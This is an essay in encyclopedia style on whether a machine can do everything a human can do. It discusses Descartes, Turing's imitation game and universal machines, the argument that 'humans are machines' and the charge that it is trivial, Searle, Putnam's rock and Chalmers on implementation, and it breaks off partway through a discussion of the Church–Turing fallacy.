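# Can a machine do everything a human can do? Universality arguments and the charge that the claim is trivial

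## What the question asks

Philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whether a machine can do everything a human can do. People who answer yes tend to argue in one of two ways. Some start from universality: a digital computer with the right program can imitate any other computer, and perhaps any physical process, including the workings of a brain. Others start from biology. If a machine is any system of parts that behave and interact according to laws, then on most scientific views the human body is a machine, so a machine that does everything a human does already exists. Critics object that the biological argument succeeds only because of how it defines "machine", so we learn nothing from it (the triviality charge). Some add that the claim has no definite meaning until someone defines "machine", "do" and "everything".

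The dispute is older than the computer. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes described the human body as a machine made by God, far better arranged than anything people build. He then imagined man-made machines with the organs and outward form of living things. He thought nobody could tell an artificial ape from a real one, but that two tests would expose an artificial human.

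One of Descartes's two tests was language. He could easily conceive of a machine that utters words, even one that cries out when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranges words to fit whatever people say to it, as the dullest person can. The other test was generality. A machine might do many things as well as any human, or better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Reason, Descartes wrote, is "an universal instrument", while a machine's organs need "a particular arrangement for each particular action". No machine could hold enough organs to cope with everything that happens in a life. An old English translation calls such a machine "morally impossible", which sounds like a remark about ethics. The argument needs the sense given in Robert Stoothoff's translation, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's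 *The Turing Test*: "for all practical purposes impossible".

Descartes' generality test assumes that a machine needs a separate organ for each action. He argued that life presents too many different occasions for any machine to have enough organs. He also believed that matter could never give rise to a rational soul, but the test does not depend on that belief. Programmable computers later put the assumption about separate organs in doubt.

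Descartes also argued that a clock's ability to measure time more exactly than any person is not evidence that it has a mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a modern system's excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify conclusions about the breadth of its abilities. But the paper disagrees with Descartes about failures, arguing that odd errors do not, on their own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If that is right, finding one thing a machine gets wrong is not enough to show that it fails the generality test.

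### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He argued that answering the original question by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to running an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, and in most retellings, the contest is between a machine and a person, and the interrogator tries to pick out the machine.

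Typed messages keep skin, voice and muscle out of the test, so that a machine isn't marked down for losing a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. This fits Turing's later remark that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

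Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The game resembles Descartes's language test, probably not by accident, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports archival evidence that Turing knew of that test when he wrote the paper. The game also covers part of the generality test, because the interrogator can change the subject.

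### Four adjustable parts

The forecast is separate from the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the percentage, the five minutes and the number of exchanges adjustable parameters, which anyone can change while keeping the test. The larger claim that a machine can do everything a human can do also has adjustable parts: which machines, which tasks, which humans, and which sense of "can".

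"Machine" can mean any law-governed system, only artefacts, or only digital computers. Descartes was thinking of the automata of his day, which had a fixed set of moving parts. Turing first said that he wished to exclude people "born in the usual manner", and then allowed only digital computers in the imitation game.

The tasks can be as narrow as typed conversation or as broad as Descartes's "all the occurrences of life". Turing collected things people said no machine would ever do: be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, do something really new. Some of these are not obviously tasks, and for several of them, success in the imitation game would not settle whether a machine could do them.

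The answer also depends on which human the machine is compared with. For language, Descartes used the least intelligent person as the standard. Turing's game needs only an ordinary player. The standard could also be the best human at each task, such as the chess champion at chess or the finest surgeon at surgery. A still higher standard is what humanity can do collectively, including work that no individual could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner.

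"Can" has at least four senses, which run from weakest to strongest. A machine is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is buildable if people could make it with the time, energy, materials and knowledge they can get. In the strongest sense, it has already been built. Each sense implies the ones before it but not the next. For example, a machine with more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide is logically possible, but it will never be built. Turing wrote that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether all digital computers would do well or whether those then available would.

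Four standards for the human and four senses of "can" give sixteen versions of the claim, and varying the machines or the tasks gives more. People can therefore seem to disagree when they do not. If one person says that a conceivable machine could match an average human in conversation, and another says that no existing machine matches the best surgeon in an operating theatre, both may be right. Confusion arises when an argument establishes a weak version, usually one about logical possibility, and its audience comes to believe a strong one.

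### One machine or many

The word "a" in "a machine can do everything" is also ambiguous. The claim can mean that for each human task there is a machine that can do it, or that a single machine can do them all. A calculator can do arithmetic, a chess program can play chess, and a translation program can translate a letter from French. Each of these tasks has a machine that can do it, but it does not follow that one machine can do all three.

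Logicians describe the difference as one of quantifier order, quantifiers being the words "every" and "there is". Write D(m, t) for "machine m does task t". The two claims are then:

- ∀t ∃m D(m, t): for every human task there is a machine that does it.
- ∃m ∀t D(m, t): there is one machine that does every human task.

The one-machine claim implies the many-machines claim, but not the reverse, as the example of the calculator and the other machines shows. The long record of machines beating humans at individual tasks supports the many-machines claim. Descartes would have conceded much of this, but he denied the one-machine claim.

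The three devices could be combined in one box. This works for three tasks and, on paper, for any finite list, but somebody must also build the selector that sends each request to the right device. That is easy if the user presses a button marked "chess", but much harder if a situation has no label and may need a bit of all three devices or something that is not in the box. This difficulty matters because, in ordinary life, working out what a situation requires may be most of the work.

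The order of the quantifiers matters for humans too. Everything that humans do is done by some human, but no single human does it all. Nobody is at once a concert violinist, a heart surgeon and a native speaker of every language. Requiring one machine to equal the best human at every task therefore sets a standard that no human has ever met. Turing used the same distinction to argue against human feelings of superiority over machines. He allowed that a person might catch out any given machine on some question, but said that nobody could triumph over all machines at once, since another machine might be cleverer still.

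### Algorithms, Turing machines and what they cannot do

Computers changed the debate because they made precise the idea of one machine that does the work of many. The idea rests on the notion of an algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) says that a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces the result in finitely many steps when followed without error, can in principle be carried out by a human with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Before electronic computers, many thousands of people did such work for a living and were called "computers".

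Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (the German word means "decision problem"), reduced that occupation to its bare elements. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, divided into squares, and looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules fixes what happens next: given the current state and the symbol on the square, the table lists what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter. This two-rule table is a version of the simplest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*:

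| State | Symbol on the square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | right | A |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape. It writes 0, moves right and enters state B. In B it writes 1, moves right and returns to A, so the tape fills with 010101 and so on forever. Slightly longer tables do arithmetic. One of them adds numbers by a procedure that requires no grasp of what a number is. The user writes each number as a row of 1s, with one extra 1 so that zero has a row too. For 3 + 4, the tape begins with four 1s, a gap and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, fills the gap with a 1, and erases one more 1, which leaves eight 1s in a row, the code for 7.

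A table of rules is text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing converted his first table, a four-state one for the same 0101 sequence, into a single 47-digit number. He then designed a universal machine, which can imitate any Turing machine when given that machine's table. One stretch of its tape holds the table, and another holds a running record of the imitated machine's state, position and tape contents. The universal machine finds the rule in the table that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the resulting entry, and repeats. It only has to find, compare, copy and erase symbols. Apart from its unlimited tape, it is a bare logical model of nearly every modern digital computer.

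This answers Descartes's point about organs, at least for tasks that an algorithm can do, since a new task requires only a new table and no new parts. But the universal machine falls between the two quantifier claims. One machine can do every such task, though somebody has to supply a different table for each. Turing said in 1950 that a computer must be programmed afresh for each machine it is to mimic. A person can turn from a sum to a conversation without being reprogrammed. To match that, one machine would have to do everything under one program, and the existence of universal machines doesn't by itself show that such a program exists.

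Something is computable if some Turing machine can produce it, with no limit on time or memory. The digits of π are computable because a Turing machine can print as many of them as anyone wants. Computability is therefore a matter of logical possibility, and some computable functions would take more memory than the universe has atoms. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The thesis does not cover anything else people do.

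Some tasks are beyond every Turing machine, even with unlimited time and memory. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

The usual proof starts by assuming that some program can decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Another program, Q, could then use it to check whether a program P would stop when fed its own text, and do the opposite. Q loops forever if P would stop, and stops if P would loop. When fed its own text, Q stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so the deciding program cannot exist. Writers often credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that it is not there. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether a given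 program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the usual proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. The result matters to the comparison with humans only if some human can do what the machines cannot, and Turing observed in 1950 that people had asserted this without any sort of proof.

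## The argument that humans are machines, so the answer is trivially yes

The shortest argument that a machine can do everything a human can do is this:

1. Humans are machines.
2. Humans can do everything that humans can do.
3. So some machines can do everything that humans can do.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If a particular surgeon is a machine, then some machine can do everything that surgeon can do, namely the surgeon. The same is true of every other person, so some machine can do each task that a human can do, which is the many-machines claim. The one-machine claim also follows if the machine only has to match a single person, but not if it has to match the best human at every task.

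The second premise is true whatever humans are like, so the argument depends on the first premise, and therefore on what "machine" means. Critics who call the argument trivial focus on that definition.

### Three meanings of "machine"

In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) treats a machine as a system of law-governed parts and adds that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be one. This definition doesn't require a maker or a purpose, so a thunderstorm and the solar system also satisfy it.

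The idea that humans are machines goes back at least to *Man a Machine* (1748), in which the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie urged readers to conclude boldly that man is a machine and that the universe contains only one substance in various forms. Much of his evidence was medical. Opium, coffee, fever and hunger all change how people think and behave, which would be strange if the soul worked independently of the body. He told of a Swiss bailiff who was a lenient judge when fasting but liable to hang the innocent after a large dinner. He compared the body to a watch, and to a machine that winds its own springs. He praised Descartes for proving that animals are machines, and dismissed Descartes's claim that humans have a separate soul as a ruse to get the idea past the theologians. La Mettrie was also more hopeful than Descartes about artificial speech. Jacques de Vaucanson had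 built a mechanical flute player and duck, and La Mettrie thought that a talking man would take still more skill, but that people should no longer regard it as impossible.

In the artefact sense, a machine is something that people designed and built. This is closer to everyday usage, in which typewriters are machines and babies are not.

In the digital-computer sense, only digital computers count as machines. Turing described such a computer as having three parts: a store, which does the job of a human calculator's paper; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as adding two numbers; and a control, which makes sure the computer follows its instructions in the right order.

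On most scientific views, humans are machines if "machine" means a law-governed system. If it means an artefact, the first premise is false and the argument fails, because humans are not artefacts. Whether humans are digital computers is disputed, partly because people disagree about brains and partly because they disagree about what counts as a digital computer.

### Turing's exclusion of people

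Turing ran into this difficulty in 1950. He wrote that the question "Can machines think?" would not be quite definite until he had specified what "machine" meant. He wanted the definition to allow every kind of engineering technique, to include working machines developed so largely by experiment that their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work, and to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He gave no reason for the exclusion, but it blocks the trivial argument that machines can think because people are machines and people think.

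Turing found the conditions hard to combine. If every technique is allowed, a team of engineers could produce a thinking machine by having a baby. He considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but rejected this because he thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from a single cell, such as a skin cell. He wrote that this would be a great feat of biology, but that people would not be inclined to call it constructing a thinking machine. So he dropped the condition that every technique be allowed and admitted only digital computers.

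Turing chose digital computers partly because electronic computers had aroused the interest in thinking machines. He also argued that the restriction was less drastic than it looked, because a digital computer with enough speed and memory is a universal machine. He conceded that the choice would be unsatisfactory if digital computers did badly in the imitation game.

The restriction made the answer to the question uncertain rather than obvious. Its drawback is that Turing's rules would exclude a machine made of living cells even if it did everything a person does.

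### Clones and neurons in a dish

Turing could have kept biological techniques and excluded people by requiring an artefact. His skin-cell person shows why that is not simple.

Nobody has reared a human from a skin cell, but biologists have gone part of the way. In the 1990s they produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, by moving the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. A team at Oregon Health & Science University has since applied the same technique to human skin cells, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana*. The team made 82 experimental eggs, induced them to discard their surplus chromosomes, and fertilised them with donated sperm. About 9 per cent developed for six days, as Castanet's *Researchers turn human skin cells into eggs* reports, and the chromosomes were abnormal.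 Work on mice is further ahead. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, according to *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), an announcement by the fertility company Conception.

Suppose a laboratory rears a human clone. The clone would exist because of engineers, but they would not have designed it. They would have copied a genome that nobody wrote, put it into an egg, and waited for the embryo to grow. Identical twins are also genetic copies of each other, and nobody regards either twin as an artefact. It seems right to say the clone was born and grew, though not in the usual way.

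However, the lack of a design cannot be the whole reason. Engineers who train a neural network choose its layout, its data and its training goal. The training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can fully explain the result. Such a network counts as a machine under Turing's condition about experimental methods. If the clone is not an artefact because nobody worked out its details, the network may not be one either. The difference seems to be one of degree, since the network's builders chose its parts and its goal and the clone's makers would have chosen neither.

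Lab-grown neural tissue is harder to classify. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a device called the CL1, which it advertises as a "code deployable biological computer". Jacobs describes how it works in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Technicians turn skin or blood cells from adult donors into stem cells, then into brain cells. The neurons live for up to six months on an array of 59 electrodes, in a sealed chamber that controls gases, temperature and waste. Software sends them electrical signals, with one kind of feedback for success and another for failure. The company has used this feedback to train neurons on the video games Pong and Doom. Nield reported in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (October 2026) that human neurons now control a walking robot too.

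People designed the CL1 and built most of it, but they did not design its neurons, which grew. Most people would probably still call it a machine. Suppose its makers kept adding cells until the tissue had the size and structure of a human brain. Each step would be small, and it is hard to see at which step the device would stop being a machine and become a person.

Regulators have faced a version of this problem. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count biological or organic systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity. On its own, that would include a clerk doing sums. Another part of the legal definition presumably excludes the clerk, because it requires an AI system to be "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The Commission therefore relies on something like the artefact sense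 of "machine".

The artefact sense still has some use, since it clearly includes laptops and excludes babies. But under it, people could satisfy the claim "an artefact can do everything a human can do" by making something very like a human. That would be a major achievement in biology, but it wouldn't show what computers can do.

### Searle's questions and answers

Near the end of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle took the meanings of "machine" one at a time in a series of questions and answers. He often says yes, which may surprise readers who know only the paper's best-known part, the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules and understands none of it.

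Searle starts by applying the trivial argument to thinking. He asks "Could a machine think?" and replies that the answer is obviously yes: "We are precisely such machines."

Searle then asks whether an artefact could think. Again he says yes, if people can make one with a nervous system sufficiently like a human one, because exactly duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. A different chemistry might also work. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

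Next he asks whether a digital computer could think. He again answers yes, if "digital computer" means anything that a computer program correctly describes at some level, because many programs correctly describe people in this sense, and people think.

Searle then asks whether something could think solely because it is a computer running the right program. He calls this the right question and says people usually confuse it with the others. His answer is no, because a program handles symbols by their shape, and in his view no amount of this gives the symbols a meaning. He concludes that only a machine could think, and only a special kind of machine, namely a brain or something with the same causal powers.

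The Chinese room argument is about thinking and understanding. The man in the room writes answers as good as a native speaker's, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that any conversation is beyond a programmed computer. It matters to the claim that a machine can do everything a human can do only if "doing what a human does" includes understanding.

Searle discusses an objection close to the trivial argument, which he calls the many mansions reply. Its supporters say that he wrongly takes artificial intelligence to be about analogue and digital computers, which are only today's technology. They say that engineers will eventually build devices that have whatever causal processes thinking requires, and that those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle has no real objection, except that the reply trivialises strong AI, his name for the view that a suitably programmed computer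 literally has a mind. The original thesis was the precise claim that mental processes are computations on formally defined symbols. That claim could be false, and Searle believed he had shown that it was. If "artificial intelligence" means whatever artificially produces and explains thinking, the thesis can no longer be tested.

This is a fair complaint about strong AI, but the many mansions reply is still a substantive prediction, because engineers may never build a device that does everything a human does. The cost might be too high, or people might never learn enough about the brain. Only the decision to call any such device artificial intelligence is trivial. Chalmers points out that an argument for machines more intelligent than people does not require those machines to be classical computers, or computers of any kind. Someone who cares about what artefacts will be able to do can therefore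 accept the many mansions reply, though it does not help settle whether the mind is a program.

### Whether everything is a digital computer

Searle's yes to the digital computer depends on a very loose definition of one. He wrote in the same paper that of course the brain is a digital computer, since everything is. Searle (2002) explains why in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first published in 1990. A carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. A digital computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. These can be voltages, water levels or positions of cogs, and one philosopher had described a system of cats, mice and cheese. By this definition any object is a digital computer, because someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor,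 because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

If that is right, humans are digital computers, and the trivial argument succeeds even when "machine" means "digital computer". But stomachs, the solar system and the state of Kansas would then be digital computers too. Searle concluded that nobody could learn how the brain works from hearing that it is a digital computer.

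The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more detailed argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) goes through it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite automaton is a system with finitely many states and rules for which state follows which. An object implements an automaton if it is a physical version of it, as a running laptop is a physical version of its program. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object open to outside influences implements every finite automaton without input or output.

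Take a rock, and an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, A and B. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always receiving gravitational and electromagnetic signals from its changing surroundings. Its states between 12:00 and 12:01 therefore differ from its states in the next minute, and so on. Call the set of states for each minute s₁, s₂ and so on up to s₇, and label the sets like this:

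| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

"A" now means "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and "B" means "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". With these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any rock and any pattern. With more intervals and other labels, the same rock would go through every step of a chess program playing a game against itself.

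If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam took this as a refutation of the view that the mind is a kind of program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the thesis that every physical system performs every computation "unlimited pancomputationalism". It explains that the thesis would make "this system computes" true of everything, and so nearly empty. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, almost everyone who writes on the philosophy of computation considers that a very bad result.

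Chalmers accepts that the labels fit what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07, but he argues that an object implements an automaton only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that did not arise. The rock went from s₁ to s₂ partly because of what was happening around it. If someone had kicked it at 12:01, it might have entered a state with no label, whereas in a real implementation A reliably leads to B. Most automata also have states they do not visit on a given run. Suppose the rules include "C leads to D". No state of the rock is labelled C, so nothing about the rock makes that rule true of it. Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace.

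Chalmers then repairs the argument himself to see how far it can go. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it) and a dial (any part that stays in whatever position someone sets). The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial provides spare states. With the dial at 1, the object goes through the run that actually happened. The states it would go through with the dial at 2 can represent a run that starts from C, and further positions can cover whatever is left. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers responds that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, as in a wind-up toy, while a person would have acted differently if the world had been slightly different.

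Requiring an object to give the right output for each input rules out the rock, as Putnam himself accepted, but it doesn't rule out every strange case. Chalmers imagines two automata that both print 0 whatever number they receive. One prints it immediately, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. An object that only prints 0 immediately, but also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, implements both automata.

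Chalmers's solution is to describe a system as many components, each in its own region of the object, and to require that the components affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A contrived object could meet this requirement only if each component kept a record of all the others. With three components, it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. The definition excludes rocks and walls, but Chalmers admits that it still allows such contrived objects as a logical possibility, and that it may be too strict for some real computers, which move data from place to place in memory.

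According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland made a different objection in 1996, which is that Putnam fits the labels to the rock after the fact. Someone must already know the steps of a chess program to label the rock's states with them, so the person who draws up the labels does the computing, not the rock.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. There is a puzzle here about consciousness, since it is hard to see why states that a brain never enters should affect what its owner feels. But Chalmers's requirement is hard to reject when the question is what a machine can do, because that includes what it would do with inputs it never receives. The rock can't add anything even though it has gone through seven labelled states,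 while a calculator can add 34 and 58 even if nobody ever enters that sum.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation would probably block the result that everything runs every program. He did not think this would help, because he held that a physical state counts as a computational state only if some observer gives it that role. Chalmers replies that observers may choose which automaton to look for, but whether an object implements it is an objective matter. This seems right once people have agreed on a definition of implementation, though Chalmers admits that his own definition has gaps.

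Even on Chalmers's account, every object implements some very simple automaton, so humans are computers in the same weak sense that rocks are. A more interesting claim, which we can't make true just by choosing a definition, is that a human implements a particular automaton that explains what the human can do, and that an electronic computer could implement it too.

### What the trivial argument proves

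Equivocation means using one word with two meanings in the same argument, so that the conclusion only appears to follow. It is easy to equivocate on "machine" in the trivial argument. The first premise, that humans are machines, is true if "machine" means a law-governed system. But people who hear the conclusion, that some machines can do everything humans can do, are likely to think of robots and computers, and the argument gives them no reason to believe anything about those.

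The blog post *If Men are Machines* objects to a reader's claim that machines can think because people are machines that think. It argues that this works only with a non-standard definition of "machines", which makes the argument both semantic and circular. Man-made machines, it says, have designers with names and serve those designers' purposes. It asks who designed people, and for what purpose, if they are machines in the same way.

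The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought the everyday meaning of "machine" was at fault. In "Are People Machines?", a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he observes that for centuries the word has suggested pulleys, levers, locomotives and typewriters, and he grants that people ought to be offended at being compared to anything so trivial. But he argues that machines are still at an early stage. Judging their future by today's examples would be like a visitor from Mars judging the prospects of life on Earth a billion years ago from clumps of cells that could not yet crawl.

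We can avoid the equivocation, without settling the correct meaning of "machine", by using the word to mean a law-governed system throughout. The premises then imply that some law-governed systems can do everything humans can do. This conclusion is not true by definition, because it depends on the first premise, that humans are machines. Descartes, who believed in a separate soul, would have rejected that premise, and the reason to accept it is what biologists and physicists have learned since. So the charge of triviality is correct about the inference, but the first premise is still a substantive claim about the world.

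Anyone who answers no on the grounds that no arrangement of matter could write a good joke or comfort a friend must believe that people are more than matter, since people do both. But Chalmers's definition is about laws, not matter, so a soul that obeyed laws of its own might satisfy it. The argument excludes the soul only if the first premise means that the laws of physics govern all of a human's parts. Most scientists would accept that stronger premise, but the argument assumes it without proof.

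The argument is also an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an example. In 1850, anyone could see from birds that an object heavier than air can fly, so no sound argument could show that the laws of nature forbid it. But nobody could learn from birds alone how to build an aeroplane, how long it would take, or whether the wings should flap. Similarly, a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so nobody can reasonably claim that its abilities require more matter or power than the universe can supply.

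The existence of humans thus proves that a machine with all the abilities of a human is logically and physically possible, but not that anyone can build one, because nobody built humans. Parents produce new people without knowing how a brain works, and they could not use the same method to produce anything else. Chalmers uses "the human brain is a machine" as only the first step of his longer emulation argument, which also needs the premise that people will become able to emulate that machine.

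The existence proof also leaves open whether a different kind of machine could do the same things. In 2013, someone asked the website AskPhilosophers whether a sufficiently advanced computer could do anything a human brain could do, if computers and the human mind are both merely physical. Heck and Rapaport (2013) both replied that this does not follow. Rapaport points out that his pencil is physical but cannot do everything his brain can. The inference fails even between human and cat brains, since each can do things the other cannot. Rapaport says, for example, that he is bad at catching mice and at landing feet first after a jump.

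Heck suggested that the brain might perform quantum computations that allow it to do things no computer could do, even in principle. Known designs for quantum computers do not support this, since an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps extremely slowly. But Heck needed only the possibility, because a brain that worked in some such way would be entirely physical and computers would still be unable to match it.

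The argument from "humans are physical" to "a computer can do what humans do" needs a premise that is true of computers but not of pencils, which are also physical. Rapaport suggested asking how much of human cognition is computable. He was hopeful that all of it is, since researchers had already shown that a great deal of it is at least partly computable. Defenders of universality rely on a bolder premise, that a computer can imitate any physical process.

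## Whether a digital computer can imitate any physical process, brains included

Turing's 1950 argument covered only what he called discrete-state machines, which jump suddenly from one definite state to another, so he did not prove that a computer can imitate any physical process. He admitted that strictly speaking there are no such machines, because everything moves continuously, but he thought it useful to treat many machines as if they worked this way. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between off and on, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

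### Turing's wheel

Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. This table gives the wheel's next position:

| Lever | Now in position 1 | Now in position 2 | Now in position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Holding the wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The lamp lights only in position 3. With that fact added, the table completely describes what the wheel does, whether the wheel is wood or brass.

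A computer can use the table to mimic the wheel. Suppose a programmer stores the three entries of the top row in places 11, 12 and 13 of the computer's memory, and the bottom row in places 21, 22 and 23. The lever sends the computer the number 10 when released and 20 when holding the wheel. Every second, the computer adds the lever's number to the current position and reads the new position from the place numbered with that total. It turns on a lamp if the new position is 3.

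Say the wheel starts in position 1, and someone leaves the lever released for two seconds, holds the wheel for one, and then lets go. The computer looks in places 11, 12, 23 and 13, and finds 2, 3, 3 and 1. Its lamp is off, on, on and off, like the wheel's.

The method works for any finite number of positions. Turing concluded that a digital computer could mimic any discrete-state machine so well that an interrogator in the imitation game could not tell the two apart. This is why a laptop can run games written for an old console.

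Turing said the computer must be fast enough, have enough storage and be given the right program. A computer that takes a minute to look up each position does not mimic a wheel that clicks every second. To provide the program, somebody must know the table or a shorter rule that generates it.

Only the shorter rule is practical for anything complicated. The wheel has three states, but the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, and nobody could write out a table with that many columns. Engineers could describe the Manchester machine because they had built it from simple parts that followed known rules, but nobody has a comparable description of a human brain.

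A brain may also not behave like a discrete-state machine. Turing wrote that in the universe as a whole, tiny differences can have overwhelming effects. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a discrete-state machine, by contrast, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. The argument about the wheel gives no reason to think that brains are like the wheel in this respect. The fact that brains and computers both use electricity gives no reason either. Turing called the importance people attached to this similarity a superstition, and pointed out that Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical digital computer in the nineteenth century.

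### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Many writers have appealed to the Church–Turing thesis to argue that a computer can imitate a brain. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent claim independently of Turing in 1936.

Turing argued for the thesis by listing what a human calculator does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his list includes writing symbols from a finite stock, looking at a limited number of squares of paper at a time, and going through a finite number of "states of mind". He then showed that a Turing machine can do the work of anyone who calculates this way. He also gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind, which a sceptic might consider much richer than the states of a machine. In this version, the calculator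 works from written notes that a machine could also follow, each with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note.

Logicians also accept the thesis because nobody has found a counterexample and because several very different accounts of "calculable by rule" define the same set of functions. Turing did not think these reasons amounted to a mathematical proof. He said of a closely related thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

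But all this evidence is about people following rules, and people do much else. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, quotes a 1948 passage in which Turing says that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. Turing had so far discussed only discipline, which he wrote "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He hoped to discover what initiative is and copy it in machines, so he evidently did not think that his 1936 argument had already done this.

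The argument does not extend to everything people do, because it assumes that a person has only finitely many states of mind. In 1980 Judson Webb used similar assumptions to argue that a human being as a whole is equivalent to a Turing machine. A person doing a sum can use only finitely many states of mind, because they would confuse states that were too alike and make mistakes. Piccinini accepts this for sums but sees no reason to believe it of people doing other things. Neuroscientists normally describe neurons with continuous quantities, which gives a brain infinitely many possible states.

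### The Church–Turing fallacy

Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, gave a name to the mistake of applying the thesis to brains. Someone commits the Church–Turing fallacy by believing that the Church–Turing thesis, or something that Church or Turing proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. One of his examples comes from Searle, who argued in 1992 that the answer to whether a digital computer can simulate the brain is "demonstrably" yes. Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

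1. A digital computer can simulate anything that has a precise enough description as a set of steps (Searle called this Church's thesis).
2. The operations of the brain have such a description.
3. So a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

Searle's first premise goes beyond Church's thesis, which covers only steps that a person could carry out with pencil and paper and no insight. A list of steps can be precise and still include one that nobody can carry out in this way, such as "write 1 if this program will ever stop, and 0 if it will not". No Turing machine can carry out this step for every program (this is the halting problem), so a process that did so would be a counterexample to the premise.

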